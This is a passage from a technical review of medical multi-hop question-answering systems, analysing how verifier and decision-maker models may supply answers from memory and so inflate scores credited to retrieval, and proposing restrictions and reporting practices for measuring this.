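Before building the system, the researchers tried several methods on the 45 practice questions. Dense retrieval compares numerical vectors that represent the texts' meaning, and sparse retrieval matches words. The counts in the last column can be calculated from the published scores.

| Label in the paper | Score | Right out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 27 |
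| GPT-4o + dense retrieval (single turn) | 0.76 | 34 |
| GPT-4o + dense retrieval (multi-turn) | 0.82 | 37 |
| GPT-4o + sparse retrieval (multi-turn) | 0.80 | 36 |
| The same with Query2Doc | 0.87 | 39 |

"Multi-turn" means different things in the two rows where it appears. With dense retrieval, GPT-4o got a second try at the questions it had left unanswered, with 32 documents instead of 16. With sparse retrieval, the unresolved questions went to o3, which the researchers told to answer directly, without documents.

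The 36 right answers in the sparse row therefore mix GPT-4o's answers from documents with o3's answers from memory. Jung and colleagues describe the second pass in their text, but the row's label doesn't mention o3, so a reader who looks only at the table would credit all nine extra answers to the search. The paper gives no score for the first pass, so o3's share is unknown. o3 added two answers if the first pass got 34 right, as it did with dense retrieval, and six if it got 30.

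It is also unclear from the text whether o3 again answered the leftover questions for the Query2Doc row, which appears beneath the sparse multi-turn row. Knowing the score before o3's pass would settle both cases.

The sample is too small to reliably detect small differences in score. One question is worth 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error on a score of 0.80 is about 12 percentage points. The researchers used the study to choose a design, and concluded that picking out failed questions by hand and trying another method on them was too slow. The decision maker automates that work, and one of the methods it can choose is answering from memory.

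### The fallback and its limit

Jung and colleagues make a reasonable case for letting the decision maker write its own answers. All three searches may miss the same page, or the same superficially similar text may mislead all three models. A system that can only choose among the models' answers would then have to return a wrong one. Some earlier systems abstain instead. The DMIS Lab system was designed to always return an answer, which makes sense in a contest where a blank scores no better than a mistake.

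In the best version, where GPT-5.2 chose among Gemini 3 Pro's candidates, the fallback produced 2.7% of the answers. The paper states that these answers come from the model's "internal parametric knowledge", so anyone who quoted the 0.87 as the accuracy of answers found by retrieval would be misattributing them.

The fallback added at most 2.7 points to the score, and only if every fallback answer was right and the system would otherwise have been wrong each time. The real contribution is probably smaller. The paper doesn't report how many fallback answers were correct, and the decision maker may sometimes have rejected a correct candidate.

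This limit assumes the rate was the same on the scored questions as overall. The teams had to answer all 10,000 questions because they didn't know which 1,000 counted. Jung and colleagues give the 2.7% as a share of "total cases". If that means 270 of the 10,000, about 27 would fall among the scored questions, provided those are typical of the rest. The rate also applies to only one pair of models. The abstract of *DMIS Lab at MedHopQA-2025* (2025), the team's original challenge paper, describes a decision maker that could "select or directly generate" answers, but the later paper gives no fallback rate for o3.

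### Memory in the choice between candidates

The 2.7% does not measure leakage through selection. When a decision maker picks a candidate because it remembers the answer, the log still records the answer as coming from a retrieval path.

Selection affects the score only on questions with both a right and a wrong candidate. The paper doesn't report how many there were. Gemini 3 Pro's three paths were wrong on 13%, 15% and 15% of questions, so the share with mixed candidates could be anywhere from about 2%, if the paths' errors overlapped as much as possible, to 43%, if they never overlapped. It is probably well below 43%, because one model wrote all the candidates and the two Wikipedia paths searched the same collection.

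A system that scores the same as its best path may still have changed many of that path's answers. For example, the decision maker could have corrected 50 of the Query2Doc path's wrong answers and made 50 correct ones wrong. In one of the paper's case studies, it replaced an imprecise medical term from that path with the right one.

Equalling the best path is also a better result than it sounds, because nobody could have known beforehand that Query2Doc would come first. Picking one of the three candidates at random would have averaged about 0.857. A majority vote would be a fairer baseline, but Jung and colleagues don't report one.

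They held the candidates fixed and changed only the decision maker. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the web answers in every row of this table.

| Model for the two Wikipedia paths | Decision maker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | o3 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.84 |

With Gemini's candidates, the choice of decision maker changed the score by 3 points, or about 30 questions in 1,000. By McNemar's test, this difference is significant if the two runs disagree on at most about 230 questions. The 1-point differences in the table would be significant only if the runs disagreed on 26 questions or fewer.

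Two results in the table are evidence against attributing the 3 points to GPT-5.2's knowledge. As the decision maker, o3 did as well as GPT-5.2, which is eight months newer. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on every path but was the worst decision maker. It scored 0.84 in that role, lower than each path it was choosing from, so picking at random would have done slightly better. A lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain that result.

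The 3 points could have other explanations. The fallback could in principle account for most of them, as GPT-5.2 used it on 2.7% of questions and the paper gives no rate for Gemini. Wording could also matter if the decision maker rephrases the answer it picks. Nguyen and colleagues, whose system came second in the challenge without any verifier, replaced their short answers with the titles of matching Wikipedia pages. Exact match rose from 78.3% to 81.1%, while the benchmark's other score, for which any wording of the right concept counts, rose only from 83.2% to 83.6%. Using the expected name for a thing can therefore add nearly 3 points to exact match on this benchmark.

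### Self-preference and better explanations

Jung and colleagues attribute Gemini's poor results to a preference for text it wrote itself. They counted how often the final answer matched exactly one path. Every decision maker favoured the web path, Gemini most of all, and the systems with the strongest preference tended to score worse. The researchers recommend using one model to generate the candidates and a different one to choose among them.

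The advice is sensible, and earlier research on model judges has found the same bias. But self-preference can't be the whole explanation. Gemini still preferred the candidate from the web when it had written all three, and GPT-5.2 preferred the web answers when they were the only ones it had not written. GPT-5.2's preference was partly justified, because the web path scored 0.85 on its own and GPT-5.2's two paths scored 0.80 and 0.81.

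Self-preference is also hard to tell apart from leakage, because a candidate written by the same model as the decision maker will tend to match the answer the decision maker would give from memory. If Gemini picks Gemini's answer, the reason may be the answer's style or its agreement with Gemini's own knowledge. Comparing each choice with the decision maker's closed-book answer would help separate the two, particularly on questions where that answer matches a candidate written by another model.

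The researchers point out a further problem with the web path, which is that by 2026 a live search could find copies of the Wikipedia pages or published solutions to the challenge. This, as well as the newer Gemini, may have contributed to the path's rise from 0.81 to 0.85.

Jung and colleagues base their case for the decision maker more on the explanations than on the exact-match score, which doesn't measure how well an answer is argued. They present a case where the Query2Doc path and the full system gave the same short answer, but the full system's explanation was more precise and better supported. The decision maker also records why it chose one candidate over another, so a reviewer can check the stated reason.

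That benefit is plausible, and a doctor might value it more than a point of accuracy. But the evidence for it is a few selected cases, and a model can write a fluent explanation from memory as easily as from a document. Medical experts could test this by grading explanations from both set-ups, without knowing which set-up produced each one, and checking them against the excerpts.

### The run that would settle it

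To explain the decision maker's contribution, the researchers would need to run it on the same saved candidates with the explanations removed and the fallback switched off. It would then receive three short answers, such as "19", "19" and "1", and could choose only by agreement or from its own knowledge. A majority vote on the same candidates would measure what agreement achieves alone, so any improvement on that vote would come from the decision maker's knowledge. Any further improvement with the explanations restored would come from reading them. The explanations may include facts that the model generating the candidate supplied from memory, so the researchers would still need to check a few against the excerpts.

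Much of the material is already public. The code repository, DMIS Lab's *DMIS at BioCreative IX MedHopQA Track* (2026), lists the decision maker's prompt and an output file for every stage. An outside auditor could count how often the candidates disagree and submit their majority answer to the leaderboard for scoring. The challenge version needs the same test with o3, because it had a different decision maker and weaker candidates, so a 2026 result for GPT-5.2 would not carry over to it.

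### One small model in every role

MedHopper has much less scope for answer leakage because it has no separate verifier that could know more than the model answering the question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, plans the search, drafts the answer, judges it and writes new queries. The system rejects generic answers such as "gene", answers of the wrong type, answers that the retrieved passages don't support, and answers that merely repeat the question's subject. Some of these checks are fixed rules and others are judgements by the model.

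When a draft fails, the model writes a new search query and tries again, up to three times. The researchers call this step query repair. The checks never supply an answer. Rejections can leak some knowledge, but in this system only knowledge that the small model already has.

Taktashov and colleagues removed one part at a time and had the leaderboard score each version on the 1,000 questions:

| Version | Score | Change |
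|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.55 | – |
| Any one of the four checks removed | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Query repair removed | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Reranking of passages removed | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Single pass, with no multi-step search or repair | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Scores rounded to two decimal places give only a range for each component's contribution. The leaderboard lists the full system at 55.0, which is 550 correct answers. A score of 0.54 could mean 535 to 544 correct answers, so each check accounts for 6 to 15 of the 550. Query repair accounts for 26 to 35.

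As with the decision makers, a 1-point difference is significant only if the two versions disagree on very few questions. All four checks show the same loss, but every version is compared with the same full system. If that system happened to do well on these questions, every alternative would look slightly worse. This may have happened. The system can add search terms from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, and the score also fell to 0.54 both when the researchers raised the limit on these terms from 10 to 20 and when they lowered it to 5. MedHopper gives identical answers each time it runs, which rules out random variation between runs but not luck in the choice of questions.

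### What removing one check can't reveal

The four losses add up to about 4 points, but this sum could overstate or understate the value of checking. If the question asks for a chromosome and the draft answer is "gene", both the filter for generic answers and the check on answer type will catch it, so the mistake gets through only if both are removed. Taktashov and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether the checks overlap, and that finding out would require tests with several removed together.

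Query repair also makes it harder to add up the effects of the checks. Repair starts only when a check fails, so the 3 points lost without it also count toward the effect of checking. Turning off all four checks would disable repair too. The single-pass version can't replace that test because it also removes the multi-step search.

The checks can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. When asked for the process that forms new blood cells, the full system answered "leukopoiesis", which is the formation of white cells only. It correctly answered "haematopoiesis" when either the filter for generic answers or the check against the passages was removed. The published losses from removing a check are net figures, so they don't show how many answers the check corrected and how many it spoiled.

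Taktashov and colleagues conclude from reading individual answers that the parts of their system mainly determine which of several plausible expressions it returns, and don't recover facts missing from the collection. In one example, some versions of the system answered a yes-or-no question with "headaches". Correcting that takes no medical knowledge, so the small gain in MedHopper from checking probably comes more from the form of the answer than from remembered facts.

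The model's memory may matter more in the drafts. The organisers based every question on two pages, but the system treated only 25.6% of the questions as multi-step and handled 73.1% with its two simplest strategies. When the search found only one of the two pages, the model had to supply the other fact from memory or guess it.

The Orphanet database is another possible source of answers, besides the passages and the model's memory. The system can put candidate gene names from Orphanet into a prompt, with an instruction to accept them only if the passages agree. On 47 rare-disease questions, the full system got 26 right, compared with 20 when the researchers changed or removed any part of the Orphanet component. The gain on the whole test was 1 point, which is a better guide than the result on these questions. They came from a sample of 100, so six more correct answers would mean a gain of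 about 6 points on the whole test if the sample were typical.

### What is missing for MedHopper

Nobody has published a closed-book score for Qwen2.5-7B on these questions, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.55, if any, came from documents. GPT-4o's baseline is not a substitute, because GPT-4o is a much stronger model.

To find out why checking improves results, the researchers would have to compare three versions of the system: one with all checks and query repair turned off, one with everything on, and one whose checks run without the passages. The third version should keep query repair and still use the passages for drafting, so that only the evidence available to the checks changes. If it did as well as the full system, the gain would come from rules about form, extra attempts or the model's memory, rather than from comparing answers with the text.

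Even that test would not show what a larger verifier would do in MedHopper. One question was which chromosome carries a gene involved in a rare overgrowth syndrome. The full system answered chromosome 11, and no version got it right, though one returned the gene name GPC3. If the question was about GPC3, the correct answer is the X chromosome. A verifier such as GPT-5.2 would probably have learned this in training and, if it could rewrite drafts, might correct the answer from memory. Running MedHopper with such a verifier, once with the passages and once without, would show how often it corrects answers from memory.

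## Limiting the verifier's influence and wording the claim

If a verifier such as GPT-5.2 corrected MedHopper's chromosome answers from memory, the developers could fairly argue that this is not a fault. They chose the verifier, its knowledge is part of their system, and the user gets the right chromosome either way.

A model that checks claims from memory can outperform one that retrieves documents. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compares ways of checking claims on nine datasets and scores their detection quality out of 100. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 without documents, while Phi-4-mini, a small model, averaged 76.5 with retrieval. GPT-4.1 did better on every dataset except a multilingual one.

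The objection holds for a claim about the whole system's accuracy on the questions tested. It does not hold for a claim that retrieval, grounding (tying answers to the supplied documents) or the checking procedure caused the gain, because the verifier's knowledge could also explain it. It also does not hold for a claim that the gain will carry over to unfamiliar documents. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six large models facts that belonged to a different question and let them use their own knowledge as well. They scored an F1 of 0.551 on questions they could already answer without any facts, and 0.006 on the others. Those models were answering questions rather than checking drafts, but a verifier that corrects from memory is also limited to what it already knows.

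A developer who wants to make either of the stronger claims could try to flag remembered answers automatically, but that doesn't work well yet. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on generators. The best ones measured how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed word, and even with these, at most 45% of the flags were right. The alternative is to restrict what the verifier can do.

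### What each restriction closes

| Restriction | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier returns only a verdict and a quotation | Written criticism, rewrites, direct answers, summaries and search queries | Rejecting drafts and choosing among them |
| A program confirms that the quotation exists | Invented quotations | Real quotations that don't support the answer |
| The verifier doesn't see the draft | Rejecting a draft because it differs from a remembered answer | Favouring passages that fit a remembered answer |
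| The verifier doesn't see the question | Working out an answer before reading the draft | Recognising a claim as true |
| The system abstains if no draft passes | Direct answers | Withholding drafts the verifier remembers to be wrong |
| A cap on retries | Ruling out one option after another | The first rejections |
| A small model trained only to judge support | Written answers, and some of the knowledge behind the verdicts | Whatever the small model does remember |
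| A verifier that knows no more than the generator | Most of the extra knowledge | Questions that only the verifier can answer |

Selective rejection is the hardest kind of leakage to prevent. Suppose the passage supports neither "19" nor "1" as the chromosome that carries RYR2. A verifier that already knows the gene is on chromosome 1 can reject "19" as unsupported, then accept "1" with a quotation that only names the gene. Neither decision looks suspicious in the log, because the rejection was correct and the acceptance includes a quotation.

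A person can find this pattern only by reading the passages for a sample of accepted and rejected drafts. If the accepted drafts often lack support, or the rejected ones often have it, the verifier is applying its standard unevenly. A developer can also have every acceptance confirmed by a second model that sees only the quotation and the claim. This makes "1" less likely to pass, but the verifier can still reject a supported draft that conflicts with its own answer.

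### Quotations, and a program to check them

If the system passes on only a verdict and a quotation, the verifier can't add "chromosome 1" unless some document contains those words. This also removes the verifier's explanation. In the graph-building tests described earlier, a pass or fail verdict alone kept 75% of the gain from detailed feedback.

Models sometimes misquote, so the program should check that the quotation appears in the passages, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. When Canedo required models to list the facts they had used, on average about 9% of the listed facts matched nothing in the prompt, even with a lenient matching program.

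A quotation may be real and still not support the verdict. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a small Llama model checked the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After they removed the sentence that supported the claim, the model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence. A program that checks only whether the quoted sentence exists in the source would have accepted that citation.

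The quotation may also be true but about something else, such as a sentence that correctly places RYR1 on chromosome 19. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on passages like this, which stated a true fact about a different entity, date or place from the one in the question. When asked directly whether such a passage applied to the question, the models identified the mismatch only 62.4% of the time, although each passage stated what it was about.

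Strict programs also reject good answers. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a fact-checking system, which they also sell. One of its rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On 29,320 test claims, the rule rejected 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones. These were just under 0.5% of each kind, so over the whole test the rule was about as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one. A quotation check will similarly reject an answer whose support is spread over two distant sentences, unless the verifier is allowed to quote both.

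### Hiding the draft or the question

A verifier that never sees the draft answer can't reject it for being wrong. It can still judge whether the passages answer the question, which is one of the two checks performed by the verifier that Baek and colleagues trained. It can't perform the other, which is detecting whether the generator ignored or misread a good passage.

Hiding the question is less useful for short answers. The *ThinknCheck* (2026) prompt for creating training data gives a model a document and a claim, but no question. A short answer such as "1" is not a claim, so the developer would have to write "the gene behind this disorder is on chromosome 1". A model can recall whether that is true as easily as it can answer the question. Anyone who copies the prompt should also remove the phrase that says the model has "access to a wealth of information", because the next sentence restricts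 the model to the facts in the document.

### Abstaining and limiting retries

If the system abstains when no draft passes, the verifier cannot answer directly. Abstaining lowers the benchmark score whenever the verifier would have been right, but in a clinic "not found" may be more useful than a guess.

Abstention can itself leak the verifier's knowledge into the score if the developer reports accuracy only on the answered questions. Suppose the generator gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the verifier uses memorized knowledge to withhold 200 of the 400 wrong answers. Accuracy on the answered questions rises from 60% to 75% (600/800), even though neither model consulted a document. The developer should also report accuracy on all the questions.

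Capping retries limits how much a verifier can reveal by rejecting drafts. In the earlier example, where the generator guesses among four options and k = 0.6, each retry added 15 percentage points. Baek and colleagues suggest up to ten tries, which is more than enough to try every option in a multiple-choice question. *MemFlow*, whose small model answers questions about long conversations and documents, allows one retry and then abstains.

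A cap gives the system fewer chances to recover from a bad search, but the loss may be small. In tests of MemFlow on 4,236 questions, the check triggered a retry for 630, and the new answer replaced the old one for 146. Only about 15 of those 146 answers (10.3%) were right.

### MemFlow's exemption for short answers

MemFlow seems well protected against leakage from its verifier. The same model, Qwen3-1.7B, drafts and checks the answers, so the verifier has no knowledge that the generator lacks, and it can output only yes or no. But the program skips the check for any answer that is six words or fewer, a bare number, or a yes or no, because, according to the paper, such answers are "almost always correct when they appear in the answer agent's output".

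The paper gives no figure for this claim, and the system's scores make it doubtful. The system scored 64.0% on HotpotQA and 34.5% on MuSiQue, two question sets whose reference answers are mostly a few words long, though it may have written longer replies.

On MedHopQA, where answers are limited to three words, the model would never check an answer against the text. It would accept "19", and it would also accept a "1" that a stronger verifier had written from memory. The developer could still truthfully report that the system has a grounding check. In the published tests, 98% of questions reached the validator, but the paper doesn't report how many of those answers then passed because of the exemption.

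A better rule would combine the short answer with its question in one sentence and check that sentence. This would add one model call for each short answer. The validator's prompts averaged 1,087 tokens, about a tenth of what the whole system used per question.

The validator also receives only the first 6,000 characters of the context, or roughly 1,500 tokens, while the contexts for LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents, averaged 4,408 tokens. If the evidence for an answer comes later in the text, the validator has to either reject a supported answer or approve it without having received the evidence.

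Removing the validator and the retry together lowered MemFlow's accuracy from 52.4% to 44.7%, or about 330 fewer correct answers. New answers after a retry account for only about 15 of these. The paper attributes the rest partly to blocked answers and abstentions, which is plausible for questions designed to have no answer. But the score also fell by 9.9 points on LongBench, where abstaining is rarely correct. The published counts don't explain that loss, so the overall 7.7-point drop is weak evidence that checking answers against the context works.

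### Small models that only judge support

A small, specialised model can serve as the verifier. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several checkers on about 3,000 claims from biographies. MiniCheck, which has under a billion parameters, was 83.1% accurate, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o.

Newer checkers are larger. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text, so they can't state a remembered answer. Kumar and colleagues found that judges without the source did little better than guessing on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Hobbs and Hinson list scores on the same benchmark as of November 15, 2026. A decision model with 9 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, and one with 27 billion had 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines two decision models with a general model,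 also scored 79.5%.

Those averages hide a weakness in catching unsupported claims, which matters for leakage. One of the decision models in the combined system accepted 89.1% of supported claims but caught only 66.6% of unsupported ones. The combined system caught 77.2% of unsupported claims but accepted only 81.9% of supported ones. On news summaries that were mostly accurate, the single model caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims and the combined system caught 33. A leaked answer can look much like these summaries, with one unsupported detail among many supported ones.

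A small checker can also rely on habit or memory, as did the one that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Adding training examples without evidence reduced this reliance, including on SciFact, a set of scientific claims the model had not trained on. After the first deletion of cited evidence, the ordinary version kept 90% of its accuracy, while the corrected version kept 8%.

The researchers say this improvement does not reduce accuracy, but on climate claims the corrected version scored 74.9% and the ordinary one 84.5%. The test contained no claims labelled "not enough information", so every abstention counted as an error and every correct guess from memory counted as a success. Some of the 9.6-point drop may therefore come from the model relying less on memory, which was the aim of the training.

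### A verifier that knows no more than the generator

Choosing a verifier with the same closed-book score as the generator removes much of the opportunity for leakage, but not all of it. Two models that each answer 60% of the questions correctly may not answer the same ones, and the verifier could at most answer all of the 40% that the generator misses. The developer therefore still has to count the questions that only the verifier can answer.

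A weaker verifier may also be worse at using evidence. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested how verifiers handle retrieved text that conflicts with their prior judgments. Within a model family, larger models did this better. Retrieved text was also more effective at filling gaps in a model's knowledge than at correcting its confident mistakes, so a less knowledgeable verifier isn't necessarily more likely to follow the text.

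### Instructions to use only the documents

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the prompt, and recent models can follow it closely. When Canedo supplied no facts, an instruction to use only the provided facts lowered the models' F1 to 0.035, from 0.299 when they could use their own knowledge. GPT-4o followed a similar instruction much less reliably when grading against false references. A verifier may behave more like GPT-4o did in that task, because it also judges a proposed answer instead of producing one.

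The instruction can lower accuracy. In the *MisleadQA* tests, Wang and colleagues told models to use only context that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. This roughly halved how often true but inapplicable passages led the models to a wrong answer, mainly because they abstained far more often, but accuracy fell when the correct passage was present.

The instruction can also distort a comparison between runs with and without evidence. Canedo at first found that supplying facts lowered F1 by 0.338 on four-step questions, but later retracted the finding because only the run with facts had included the strict instruction. When both runs included it, supplying facts raised F1 by 0.147, although 12 questions were too few for a firm conclusion.

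A leakage test needs the neutral prompt described earlier in both runs, not the strict instruction, and the answer format should stay the same. Canedo could not measure how much the strict instruction hurts performance when the facts are correct, because the instruction came with a required answer format, and changing how the scoring program read free-form answers reversed the result.

### What to report

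A reader can judge where a gain came from if the developer publishes five things:

1. The verifier's full prompt, everything it sees, everything it may write and which part of the system reads it, with the retry limit and any exemptions.
2. The closed-book score of every model, with its exact version, and the number of questions that only the verifier could answer.
3. The scores with no verifier, with a verifier but no passages, and with both. The developer should also say which prompt each run used.
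4. The number of drafts the verifier fixed, the number it broke and the number of questions left unanswered. Correction can do real damage, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, a lower error rate can hide a loss of correct answers.
5. The number of final answers that the verifier wrote itself, and how many of them were right.

A run with unrelated documents can't replace the run with no passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments in which models abandoned known answers in over 60% of cases after reading an irrelevant passage.

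Trade secrets are not a good reason to withhold the results for each question. Hobbs and Hinson keep their prompts and rules private, but they released the scoring program and the prediction for every test claim. Outsiders can use files like these to count the answers that the verifier fixed and broke, if the developer also includes the draft answers.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

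The invented test of 1,000 questions shows how the wording of a claim should depend on the evidence.

The weakest claim is "Adding this verifier raised exact match on this benchmark from 71% to 77%." Supporting it requires scores for the same drafts before and after verification, the name of the verifier and a test for chance. If the verifier fixed 80 drafts and broke 20, McNemar's test gives z = 60/√100 = 6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The claim is true even if the corrections came from the verifier's own knowledge, but readers should also know that the verifier scores 65% alone.

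The claim "checking answers against the retrieved passages caused the gain" needs more evidence. The verifier has to do better with the passages than without them, by more than chance would explain, and the developer has to sort the individual corrections by whether the passages could have determined them. For the invented test, a fair claim would be "the passages could have determined 50 of the 80 corrections, but the verifier would have made 44 of those 50 from memory anyway".

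The strongest claim is "the verifier will also improve answers about documents it has never seen". Supporting it requires a gain on questions that the verifier can't answer closed-book, preferably drawn from the kind of documents the system will be used on. A clean contamination check is not enough, as *LiveBrowseComp* also notes.

The invented test has 350 questions whose answers the verifier doesn't know. On these, it corrected 8 wrong drafts and made 14 right ones wrong, so the strongest claim has no support, even though the 6-point gain on the whole test is real. This difference could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that the verifier does harm on unfamiliar questions either. If the verifier kept changing right answers to wrong or wrong to right at the same combined rate, 22 in 350, the developer would need about 1,200 unfamiliar questions to reliably detect a 2-point gain.
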